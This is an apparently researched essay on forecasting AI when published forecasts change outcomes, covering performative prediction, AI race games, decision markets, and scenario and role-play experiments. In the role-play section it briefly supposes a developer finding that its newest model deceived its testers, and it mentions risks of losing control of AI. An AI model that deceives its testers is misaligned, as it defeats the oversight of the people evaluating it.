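The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) answered him with a theorem, and Herbert Simon published a similar result about election polls the same year.

Let P be the public forecast and R(P) the outcome once people have heard it. A forecast P* remains correct after people respond to it if R(P*) = P*. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that such a forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and if the outcome stays within fixed bounds. For a probability, R can be drawn as a curve in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. The two are equal along the diagonal from bottom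 left to top right. Because the curve runs unbroken from the left edge to the right edge, it must meet the diagonal at least once, and any point where it does gives a P*.

The theorem proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster has to know the whole response R, including how much people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. In the disaster example, the body needed to know the 0.9 and the 0.6 to arrive at 56%. No one knows the equivalent numbers for how the US and Chinese governments would react to a published probability of an AI disaster.

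Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, weakened the result further. In his model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well-behaved, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

Continuity is also a strong assumption, because policies triggered at a threshold break it. Suppose governments have agreed to restrict AI training if the published probability of disaster goes above 50%, and that the true probability is 20% with restrictions and 70% without them. If the forecaster announces 50% or less, there are no restrictions and the true probability is 70%. If she announces more than 50%, the restrictions lower it to 20%. Her forecast is wrong in both cases. Planners recommend triggers because they make people act on time, but tying a trigger to a forecast can make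 it impossible to publish a correct one.

Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can get around this problem by picking the forecast partly at random. In the trigger example, she could announce 50% with probability 0.6 and slightly above 50% with probability 0.4. The disaster would then happen with probability 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%, so on average she would be right. He proves that a forecaster can always learn such a rule efficiently from data, however abruptly people respond.

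His method needs many rounds of forecasts and outcomes, and its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. That suits a school that predicts which of thousands of pupils will struggle and gives extra help to those below a cut-off, but humanity will probably go through the arrival of transformative AI only once. A government waiting for advice on whether to restrict AI training would also find the forecaster's use of a lottery rather strange.

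### Good scores and bad outcomes

Computer scientists now study these effects as performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) starts with a company that trains a model, acts on its predictions, and finds that the world has changed and the model no longer fits. The company retrains the model on new data, and the world changes again.

One might want a predictive model to be stable or optimal. A stable model is the best available one for the world it brings about, so retraining would leave it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest error when each candidate is judged in the world it would bring about. The two are the same when predictions have no influence, but generally differ otherwise.

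Retraining converges to a stable model if the measure of error is well-behaved and the world doesn't respond too strongly to small changes in the model. The disaster forecast meets these conditions. If the official body updates its figure each year to match the latest true probability, it announces 90%, 36%, 68%, 49%, 61% and so on, approaching 56%. If each extra point on the forecast cut the risk by more than a point, the swings would grow.

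The difference between stable and optimal forecasts matters for any scheme that scores forecasters. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast of 50% for an AI race leaves its true probability at 70%, and every ten points added to the forecast add two points to the true probability, because rivals prepare for what they expect. A forecast of 75% is stable because it matches the true probability that results. But the optimal forecast is about 83%, which gets a slightly better expected score although the true probability is then only about 77%. By exaggerating, the forecaster makes the race more likely and therefore easier to predict, which improves her score more than the inaccuracy lowers it.

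A single member of a large forecasting crowd has little reason to do this because nobody changes course because of one person's forecast. A famous forecaster, or a government issuing an official estimate, has more reason to. Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal to score forecasters on questions drawn from scenarios would therefore work best while few people pay attention to it, though its purpose is to get policymakers to pay attention.

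Stable forecasts can also be almost useless. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which methods that look for stable predictions settle on those with the greatest error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* contains an example in which every forecast nearly comes true, so announcing 0% makes the event 1% likely and announcing 100% makes it 99% likely. A forecaster who randomises around 50% is right on average but can't tell anyone whether the event will happen. Announcing either 0% or 100% would score much better. Both get the same excellent score, so accuracy gives no reason to choose between them, even if the event is a war that one announcement almost certainly prevents and the other nearly guarantees.

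Perdomo and colleagues' theory assumes that the response to a model stays fixed, so the same model has the same effect whenever someone uses it. That assumption is doubtful for AI because governments that receive a second warning remember how the first one turned out. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes its aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the distribution they create. In AI policy, nobody has yet observed enough of that distribution to begin that search.

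### Moore's law

Moore's law is the best-known self-fulfilling forecast in technology. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate, and expected this to continue. By 1994, according to Sarma and colleagues, the Semiconductor Industry Association was using his forecast as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so that firms, investors and governments could coordinate their research and spending. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep up with the predicted rate would fall behind.

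A chip needs new materials, new machines and new design software from different companies, and each is a poor investment if the others arrive three years later. A shared target date lets each company invest expecting the others to be ready. Sarma and colleagues conclude that a forecast which becomes a common target can be useful in its own right, and that shared AI timelines could similarly help coordinate safety research and regulation.

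Moore's law worked as a target only because it was feasible. If the industry had agreed on a doubling every three months, engineers would have missed the target and the roadmap would have lost its authority. By adopting the forecast, the industry settled on one of the paths that physics and budgets allowed.

Chip makers could coordinate around a published trend without first weighing up whether faster chips were a good thing. If AI developers come to treat a published trend in AI capability as the pace they must keep, they will coordinate in the same way, but they may reach dangerous capabilities sooner than any of them would have chosen.

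### Two developers and a safety test

When actors respond to one another, several outcomes may each be self-sustaining, and a forecast can determine which one occurs. In an example with invented payoffs, two frontier developers each choose whether to put a new model through months of safety testing or skip it.

| | The other tests | The other skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | 4 | 0 |
| **Skip** | 3 | 2 |

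Both developers do best if both test. A developer that tests alone loses its customers to the other, and if both skip testing, they share a market that neither trusts much. Neither gains by switching alone when both are testing (it would get 3 instead of 4) or when both are skipping (0 instead of 2). Game theorists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium, and this kind of game an assurance game.

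Let q be the probability a developer assigns to the other developer testing. The developer's expected payoff is 4q from testing and 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q from skipping. Testing is therefore better when 4q > 2 + q, which means q > 2/3.

If a respected institute announces a 70% chance that each developer will test, and both developers believe it, both test. If it announces 60%, both skip testing. The forecasts differ by ten points, less than most forecasters' margin of error, but one leads to an outcome worth twice as much to each developer as the other. Both forecasts are also inaccurate, because testing is certain after the first and doesn't happen after the second.

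The regret rule gives bad advice here. A developer that skips testing when the other tests gets one point less than it could have, while a developer that tests when the other skips gets two points less. A cautious planner at each company would therefore recommend skipping, and each developer would end up with 2 points instead of 4. The rule treats the other developer's choice as an outside event, even though that developer also has a planner working through the same table.

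How much developers believe the forecast matters as much as what it says. Suppose each developer starts out 50% confident that the other will test, and moves only halfway towards whatever the institute announces. A forecast of 80% then raises its confidence to 65%, just short of the two-thirds it needs, and the institute has to announce more than 83% to get any testing at all. Testing is also harder to achieve with more developers. If there are five, and one skipping is enough to spoil the benefits for the rest, each has to think it more than two-thirds likely that all four others will test. If their decisions are independent, that means about 90% confidence in each of them.

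Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", such as depositors in a bank run. Those who do the opposite are "hermits", like drivers who avoid the road they expect everyone else to take. He finds that when everyone is a tracker, a public forecast can be correct if people fully believe it, even where nobody could have made a correct private one, because the announcement determines what people expect and therefore do. The main obstacle is then the forecaster's credibility. When hermits only partly correct their expectations after each mistake, the outcome stabilizes by itself, so the difficulty is predicting where.

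AI involves both trackers and hermits. The developers in the testing game are trackers. A government that funds safety research only if it expects others not to is a hermit, and telling it that other governments are about to spend generously could leave the research without funds. An institute should find out which kind of audience it has before publishing an encouraging forecast about cooperation.

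The developers could also coordinate better through an agreement than by waiting for a forecast. Each could promise to test if the other does, and let inspectors confirm that it is testing. Neither has a reason to stop once it can see that the other is testing.

### Racing for a lead

A small change to the payoffs removes this opportunity. If being the only one to skip testing is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to release takes the whole market, each developer does better by skipping tests, no matter what the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so no forecast about the other developer gives either of them a reason to test.

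Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of winner-takes-all contest in *Racing to the Precipice*, which first appeared in 2013. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care builds the first transformative AI. The probability that this AI is safe equals the level of care the winning team chose.

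Consider two teams that each think the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. If the leader's capability is 0.7 and the follower's is 0.4, the leader can take 0.3 of care and stay in front even if the follower takes none. The leader takes only that much, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. The risk depends on how close the race is and how much the teams dislike losing to each other. Teams that mind a rival's success less can be more careful with the same lead.

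Their most surprising result is that teams take more care when they know less, because neither can tell how little it would take to win. One can check this by hand in this simple case. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average lead is then one third, so if both teams can see both capabilities, the average chance of disaster is two-thirds. If neither team knows even its own capability, each chooses a care level of 0.5, where the safety gained from a little more care would equal the loss in the chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is one half.

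This is a problem for foresight, which depends on publishing signposts of who is ahead. In the testing game, however, information helps, because each developer wants to know whether the other is being careful. Publishing a ranking of the most capable models may therefore have the opposite effect from publishing an inspection of safety practices, and a government could reasonably support publishing the inspection while having doubts about publishing the ranking.

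It therefore matters whether the real contest is closer to an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race between states to build superintelligent AI is a trust dilemma, which is another name for an assurance game. They reason that the assumptions that would motivate such a race, above all that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, also imply that racing would be extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risk of war and of losing control of the AI. If so, each state should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

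The argument holds only if both governments believe in the danger. A government that expects to win safely would still value racing alone at 5, even if its rival values it at 3. Forecasts can therefore affect the outcome by changing how much each side values winning, as well as what it expects the other to do. A credible forecast that the winner would probably lose control of its AI lowers the value of winning, and could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which cooperation can last.

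### Why a conditional forecast can mislead

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if some other event or decision occurs. Sarma and colleagues recommend such forecasts because ordinary ones often don't help much with decisions. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether anything she does would change that. They suggest asking how timelines or capabilities would differ under various investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

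A conditional forecast can be perfectly accurate and still point to the wrong decision, even though it seems to deal with reflexivity too by including the actor's choice in the question. Suppose a government might pause the training of the largest AI models, and AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. Governments can partly tell which is true, so they pause more often when AI is dangerous.

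| | Chance of a pause | Chance of serious harm with a pause | Chance of serious harm without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous world** | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| **Safe world** | 20% | 2% | 4% |

A pause halves the harm in either world. Now ask a perfect forecaster how likely harm is if the government pauses. Four-fifths of pauses occur in the dangerous world, so the answer is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%.

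Only one-fifth of the cases without a pause occur in the dangerous world, so the chance of harm without one is

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4% = 11.2%.

The chance of harm would be 11% if a minister always paused and 22% if she never did. But if she compared the forecaster's two figures, she would conclude that pausing makes harm almost 50% more likely. The forecaster correctly treated a pause as evidence that the world is dangerous, just as a hospital stay is evidence that someone is ill.

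Statisticians call this confounding. The minister needs to know what would happen if someone imposed a pause regardless of the reasons that usually lead to one. Perdomo and colleagues likewise define the response in their theory as the result of an intervention that sets the model from outside.

One remedy is to ask forecasters about each world separately. A forecaster who puts the chance of harm at 20% with a pause and 40% without one in the dangerous world, and at 2% and 4% in the safe one, is telling the minister that a pause halves the risk in both. This requires a definition of "dangerous" that is precise enough for forecasters to use, perhaps one based on the results of a named set of tests. But if the government also has secret intelligence about a rival's model, its decision would still reflect information that the forecasters lack.

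### What a decision market would require

Decision markets are meant to produce conditional forecasts that a government can act on. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for a form of government that would use them. In one market, traders buy contracts that pay out if the government pauses and serious harm occurs. If the government doesn't pause, traders get their money back. A second market works the same way for not pausing. Each price is an estimate of the chance of harm under that policy, and the government chooses the policy with the lower estimate.

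If traders expect the government to decide as in the example, using information the traders don't have, they will price the contracts at 16.4% and 11.2%, and following the market would lead to the same bad decision as following the perfect forecaster. The bias disappears if the traders know everything relevant that the government will know when it decides, because they then learn nothing new about the danger from its decision.

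A government that always follows market prices also gives traders a reason to manipulate them, because nobody finds out what the rejected policy would have done. A trader can bid up a contract that pays out if harm occurs under a policy she dislikes, then get her money back when the government rejects that policy. Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues showed in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011) that honest trading requires the government to give every policy some chance of being chosen, even one that prices suggest is worse, and to scale up the payouts when an unlikely policy is chosen.

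A lottery can also remove the confounding. The government could decide by random draw in 2% of cases, half of them in favour of a pause, and pay out on the contracts only in those cases. The draw is as likely to favour a pause in a dangerous world as in a safe one, so traders would price harm at 11% with a pause and 22% without, which are the numbers the minister wanted. Each contract would have only a 1% chance of counting, so its stakes would need to be about a hundred times as large to make it worth trading.

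The government would have to honour the draw, though, even if that meant letting a company train a model that the government's own experts thought dangerous. A city can experiment like this with parking fees, but it is very hard to imagine any government doing so with frontier AI. If traders don't expect the government to keep its word, the prices stop being informative.

Even if the government honoured the lottery, other actors' responses would create a further difficulty. When a government pauses deliberately, its rivals may infer that it has seen something alarming and slow down too. If it pauses because of a draw, they learn nothing about the danger and may simply use the time to catch up. The lottery therefore doesn't measure the effect of the deliberate pause the minister is considering. To estimate that effect, forecasters would still have to guess how rivals would interpret the decision.

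### What nobody can choose

All these difficulties concern choices, which can change outcomes only within limits. In the first disaster example, the true probability always lies between 30% and 90%, whatever the official body announces. A planner who knew those bounds could safely ignore any plan that required the risk to be below 30%, even without knowing which forecast would be published.

Chips, electric power and capital set comparable bounds on AI. If a training run needs a million of the newest chips and factories can deliver only half a million to all customers this year, no company can complete the run this year, however much it fears its rivals. Shell's planners looked for "predetermined elements", events that have already happened or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. Orders for power stations and chip factories are good candidates because they show,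 some years in advance, roughly how much power and how many chips will be available.

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment among the most robust signals of where AI is heading, and specific predictions of when it will arrive among the least robust. They base these ratings on how consistent and independent each signal is, not on how well it predicts a date.

The case is stronger for computing power than for capital. The same RAND report acknowledges that investors put money into AI partly because they have heard that transformative AI is near. A planner who takes rising investment as confirmation of short timelines may therefore be treating an effect of the forecasts as independent evidence for them. The report also rates the general shift towards earlier dates as robust, though it warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives,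 which can lead them to make the same errors.

Limits on chips and power restrict how fast AI can advance, so they can rule out some early dates for transformative AI but no late ones. A limit on computing power limits capability only loosely, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. These limits are also less fixed over longer periods. Nobody can build a chip factory in six months, but over ten years governments and investors decide how many factories there are, and an export ban can reduce one country's supply much sooner than that. A factor that is contextual in a plan for next year may therefore be a choice made by strategic actors in a plan for the next decade.

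## Experiments on scenarios, role-play and judgement

Limits on chips and power still leave rivals many choices, so a planner needs a way to judge which they will make. Researchers have tested several tools that might help, including scenarios, role-play and training in probability. Many of the experiments involve students and fairly small disputes, but most have something that real planning lacks, such as a comparison group or a known answer.

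### Picturing an event makes it seem more likely

Before the US presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People tended to expect the result they had imagined, although the exercise had taught them nothing about the candidates. Steven Sherman and colleagues reported in 1985 that students thought they were more likely to catch an invented disease if its symptoms were easy to imagine, such as headaches, than if they were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver.

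Readers of AI scenarios may overrate an arms race between two governments, because it resembles many films and history books, and underrate a future in which AI systems have goals unlike anything readers know.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman measured the effect of added detail in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda as outspoken, bright and concerned about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first can't be more likely than the second. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction effect.

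Some critics reply that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. That objection doesn't apply to an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman ran in 1982 on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Nobody saw both versions, so nobody could have interpreted one by comparing it with the other. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave the participants a reason for the break, and they judged the more specific scenario over three times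 as likely.

### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Tetlock found a related problem in the scenario exercises he describes in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts judged how likely various futures were for countries such as Canada, then worked through more detailed versions of those futures. Exactly one of the futures had to happen, so their probabilities should have added up to one, but after the exercise the experts' estimates added up to more than one. The exercises didn't make the experts more accurate either.

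The effect was greater among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories, than among hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but their open-mindedness seems to have hurt them here, because they could see how almost any scenario might come true.

An invented example shows how the arithmetic goes wrong. An official puts the chance of an AI arms race by 2030 at 40% and the chance of no race at 60%. A foresight team then gives her four stories in which a race begins with a crisis over Taiwan, a stolen model, a sudden technical advance or a failed treaty. She treats these as separate possibilities and finds each one 20% likely. That makes

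4 × 20% = 80%

for a race. The team wrote no stories about how a race might be avoided, so she leaves that at 60%, and her probabilities now total 140%. If she bet on her beliefs, she would pay up to $140 for a set of tickets of which exactly one will pay $100.

She could divide everything by 1.4 to bring the total back to 100%. But the chance of a race would then be 57%, up from 40%, largely because the team wrote four stories about races and none about restraint. It is safer to write down the broad probabilities first and then divide them among the detailed stories, so that the four routes to a race total no more than 40%. If the stolen model is a danger she had overlooked, though, 40% was too low and she ought to raise it. The arithmetic shows that her numbers are inconsistent, but she can't use it to tell whether she has learned something or has only been impressed by a story.

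### Training forecasters to use scenarios

The Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. It gave about an hour of training to randomly chosen volunteers and scored everyone's accuracy. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the two courses the project offered in the first year. Probability training taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. Scenario training taught them to question their assumptions, identify the main causes, consider the best and worst cases, and keep their probabilities consistent.

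Training of either kind improved Brier scores by around 10%, according to *Better forecasting*, a set of course notes on decision-making. That is a modest gain, about the same as the difference between a forecaster who says 82% and is right 82% of the time (an expected score of about 0.30) and one who says 84% and is right 84% of the time (about 0.27).

The scenario course began with the rule that probabilities must add up to one, which Tetlock's experts had broken, and it didn't ask anyone to write long stories about 2050. Its results therefore don't show that writing scenarios improves accuracy as much as studying probability does. The project also merged the scenario and probability courses after the first year, so later results can't separate their effects. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) credits training in probabilistic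 reasoning as one of five causes of the team's success, though the merged course still told people to imagine possible futures.

Some of the improvement came from effort, because trained forecasters made more predictions on each question. When they recorded which parts of the training they had used, only comparison with similar past cases had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. That technique is hard to apply to transformative AI, which has so few similar past cases. Most of the questions also concerned events between a month and a year away. Kokotajlo accepts that the results are not direct evidence of how predictable advanced AI is, but thinks the good habits they identified are general enough to be worth copying.

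### Confidence, changed minds and flexible plans

Scenarios might help a planner even if they don't improve her forecasts, for example by making her less sure of a bad plan. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three earlier experiments on how scenario planning affects managers' judgement, by Schoemaker (1993), Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), and Meissner and Wulf (2013). The participants in all three were students.

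| Study | Participants | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | MBA students | Confidence | Wider ranges around their forecasts, so less confidence |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Psychology undergraduates | Confidence | More confidence in long-range forecasts |
| Meissner and Wulf | Students | Framing bias and self-rated decision quality | Less bias, higher ratings |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts | Confidence, changes of mind and preference for flexibility | No overall change in confidence, many changed minds, more flexible choices |
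| Good Judgment Project | Volunteer forecasters | Accuracy | Brier scores about 10% better |

Schoemaker's students were less confident after using scenarios, while Kuhn and Sniezek's were more confident than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges just from thinking about the subject for longer. A change in confidence is good only if the earlier confidence was unjustified. Meissner and Wulf's result is more encouraging, because framing bias (choosing differently when the same facts are presented as a loss rather than a gain) is clearly a fault. But people may rate their decisions highly just because they spent hours on a planning exercise.

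Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies that were choosing investments, such as highways and ports, for the next thirty years. The agencies had invited company executives, government planners and other experts on the region. Each expert judged the investments before seeing any scenario, again after spending a morning on one scenario, and a third time after hearing how the investments fared in all the scenarios.

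By the end of the day, the experts had changed 55% of their judgements in the first workshop and almost 70% in the second. Average confidence in the second workshop rose only from 0.811 to 0.814, on a scale where 1 means certainty. Without a control group, it is unclear how many judgements would have changed just because the experts answered the same questions twice.

When experts changed their minds after a single scenario about an investment that was useful in it, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47% for all investments. For investments that were wasteful in the scenario, 69% of the changes were unfavourable. Experts who had been certain beforehand were about half as likely to change their minds. The researchers used votes from the same groups of experts to decide which investments were useful or wasteful, so the direction of these changes is less surprising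 than it looks.

The researchers had randomly assigned experts to scenarios within each type of employer. The scenario an expert studied affected what she recommended for the next thirty years, although she had learned nothing about how likely it was. This looks a lot like what happened with Carroll's voters, who pictured a candidate's victory. It is also a good reason never to show an official just one AI scenario, however well researched.

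The third workshop offers the best evidence that scenarios help. Twenty-seven experts chose a strategy for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. After the experts considered several scenarios, the share of choices for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. The statistical test treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them, so the result is less certain than it appears. Flexibility was also fairly safe for these agencies because they had no rival who might be alarmed if they kept their options open.

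### Acting out a conflict to predict its outcome

None of these experiments tested whether people can predict how an opponent will react. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, became interested in that problem partly because of a role-play at Contact Energy, an electricity company. In 1999 the New Zealand government split its remaining generating business into three, and Contact Energy wanted to know how its new competitors would behave. Its executives played the managers of the generating companies, but they acted so differently from how they thought companies should behave that they ignored the exercise. One of the company's general managers later told Green that the role-play had predicted the market correctly, and that ignoring it had been costly.

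Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested the method on six real disputes, using material on four of them collected by J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School. He wrote a short list of possible decisions for each dispute and disguised some of the disputes. Students using their own judgement read the description and picked the decision they thought most likely, and game theorists did the same by email. For the role-plays, each student received one role, read about the dispute and then met the others in character. They negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. Green counted a forecast as correct if it matched the real parties' decision.

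Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, dropped one of these disputes and added three more. The combined results cover 354 forecasts by students using their own judgement, 101 forecasts by game theorists, and 105 role-plays.

| Dispute | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
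| American football players and team owners argue over revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel managers disagree about buying new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria approach war over river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
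| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

Role-play did better than the game theorists in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1/2⁸, or about 0.4%. Few people would have expected this result. Green asked 77 people, many of them academics, students or managers, how accurate each method would be. Their median guesses were 40% for role-play and 50% for game theorists.

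Pooling widens the gap. The most common result among the role-plays of a dispute was correct in seven of the eight cases, and the most common forecast among game theorists was correct in three. Role-plays can give a useful warning even when their most common result is wrong. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, recalls a negotiation over journal royalties with the publisher John Wiley. The contract was cancelled, which had a 12% chance according to unaided judgement and a 42% chance according to role-plays.

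Experts on conflict don't seem to forecast better than students when both rely on judgement alone. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by students, and neither group did much better than guessing.

Advisers often tell negotiators to consider the other side's point of view, but this doesn't seem to be enough either. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, asked people to think carefully about how each party would see a dispute, without acting it out. Across nine disputes, forecasts by 27 students at a naval postgraduate school were right 31% of the time and those by 103 less experienced students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Role-plays of the same disputes were right 60% of the time. The benefit therefore seems to come from the interaction. In a role-play, another person supplies the other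 side's replies, whereas someone thinking alone has to guess both those replies and how they would respond, so an early mistake affects every later guess.

### Doubts about the role-play results

The studies are a better test of game theorists than of game theory. Green contacted 558 people for the 2002 study and received usable forecasts from 21, who spent about 40 minutes on each dispute. Five students rated how far the forecasters' explanations showed the use of game theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Green acknowledges that nothing suggests the game theorists built formal models, and he proposes a study that would require them to. But he points out that those who had more experience or spent more time were no more accurate.

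The choice of disputes may also have mattered. In 2002 the game theorists did best by far on a case about a drug company whose board had to decide what to do about a harmful product, scoring 84% against 76% for role-play. Armstrong excluded this case because the consumers took no part in it, so there was no interaction to simulate. The exclusion is consistent with his argument the year before that role-play suits interactions, but he made it after seeing the results. It lowered the game theorists' average from 37% to 28%, the same as guessing.

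In separate commentaries, Ido Erev and colleagues and Paul Goodwin suggested that game theory might work better on other kinds of conflict. Green responded by adding the three new disputes, which resembled cases that game theorists had chosen for their own research. The game theorists improved to 39%, but role-play reached 63%. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post about the debate, reports a different objection from Gary Bolton. He argued that designing a role-play already requires some game theory, because someone has to decide who the players are and what they can do, which would make the two methods less like competitors than they appear.

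More seriously, Green wrote most of the lists of possible decisions after the disputes had ended. Someone who knows how a dispute ended may describe it in a way that emphasises whatever led to that outcome. All the methods used the same descriptions, so this shouldn't automatically favour role-play, but role-players may respond more strongly to such hints because they spend an hour acting out the dispute.

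Independent replication would help settle these doubts. The follow-up studies come from Green and Armstrong, and Armstrong was hardly neutral. He had developed the method and supplied much of the data. With the editor's permission, he also told Green that the journal would accept the 2002 paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. Armstrong disclosed all this and called for someone who believes in game theory to repeat the work. Green wrote in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that the commentators' concerns did not threaten his conclusion, but it would carry more weight if one of them had tested it.

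Role-play was the most accurate method in Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, but experts also did better than chance when they listed similar past conflicts and used them systematically. For AI, these might include nuclear arms control or export controls on computers, but as with the Good Judgment Project's comparison cases, planners would disagree about which ones are similar enough.

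### From one dispute to a contest over AI

Green chose conflicts between a few decision-makers with a lot at stake, which also describes frontier AI. The dispute between Iraq and Syria involved two governments preparing for war. His work is therefore more relevant to an AI race than most forecasting research, which doesn't require forecasters to imagine how two parties would respond to each other.

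But each of his disputes ended in a single decision, whereas a contest over AI may involve dozens. Suppose that its outcome depends on five decisions in a row, and that a role-play has a 62% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all five right is

0.62⁵ ≈ 9%.

Guessing, at Green's 28% success rate, would get all five steps right less than once in 500 attempts, so role-play is far better but still nearly always wrong. If planners ran about ten role-plays at each step and used the most common result, they might be right seven times in eight at each step, as Green was, and right at all five steps about 51% of the time (0.875⁵). Eight disputes are too few to make that figure reliable. The calculation also assumes that mistakes at different steps are unrelated, but a group that misunderstands one government will probably misunderstand it every time.

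Green's players also had a list of possible outcomes that included the real one. In 2026 nobody can write a complete list of what the US and Chinese governments might do about AI in 2030, partly because the technology may offer choices that don't exist yet. Role-play is therefore better suited to a decision that a government is already considering. A government could use it to predict how chip suppliers and rival states will respond to a particular export rule this year, but shouldn't expect it to predict who will lead in AI by 2035.

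It is less clear how much the players need to know. Green gave the chairman's role in the steel dispute to students who considered themselves natural leaders, and financial roles to those good with numbers, but these groups did about as well as the others. This suggests that planners may not need real ministers or chief executives to play these roles. However, an ordinary student knows roughly what it is like to want higher pay, and probably has much less idea what a developer would do if it found that its newest model had deceived its testers.

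Researchers have also begun to replace the human players with language models. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models play a repeated security dilemma, a game in which each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other. The study records the models' private reasoning and public messages. The paper presents such experiments as a way to generate hypotheses and test intuitions, and warns that they can't replace experiments on people. Their results also can't be compared with a real decision, the comparison that made Green's studies informative.

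Role-play also lets organisers test how rivals react to a pause in AI training without the confounding that can make a conditional forecast misleading. They could give twenty groups the same briefing, tell ten chosen at random that the government has paused training, and compare how the rivals respond. Any consistent difference would come from the pause, at least within the game. Green's studies can't show whether a real pause would have the same effect, because each of his disputes happened only once and nobody knows how it would have ended if one side had begun differently.

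## AI forecasts and published scenarios compared with what happened

Planners who want to look further ahead than role-play allows rely mostly on published forecasts and scenarios, several of which are now old enough to compare with events. Anyone can check predictions of technical trends, such as test scores and revenue, against the record. Predictions of what developers and governments will do are harder to score, because a scenario may describe the right kind of action but get the timing or the actor wrong.

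### What forecasters expected in 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, partly to find out whether people with opposing views of the threats to humanity could change one another's minds. The 169 entrants included experts in fields such as AI or biological weapons, and superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. Events have since settled 38 of the 172 questions, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes.

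Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group put on what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
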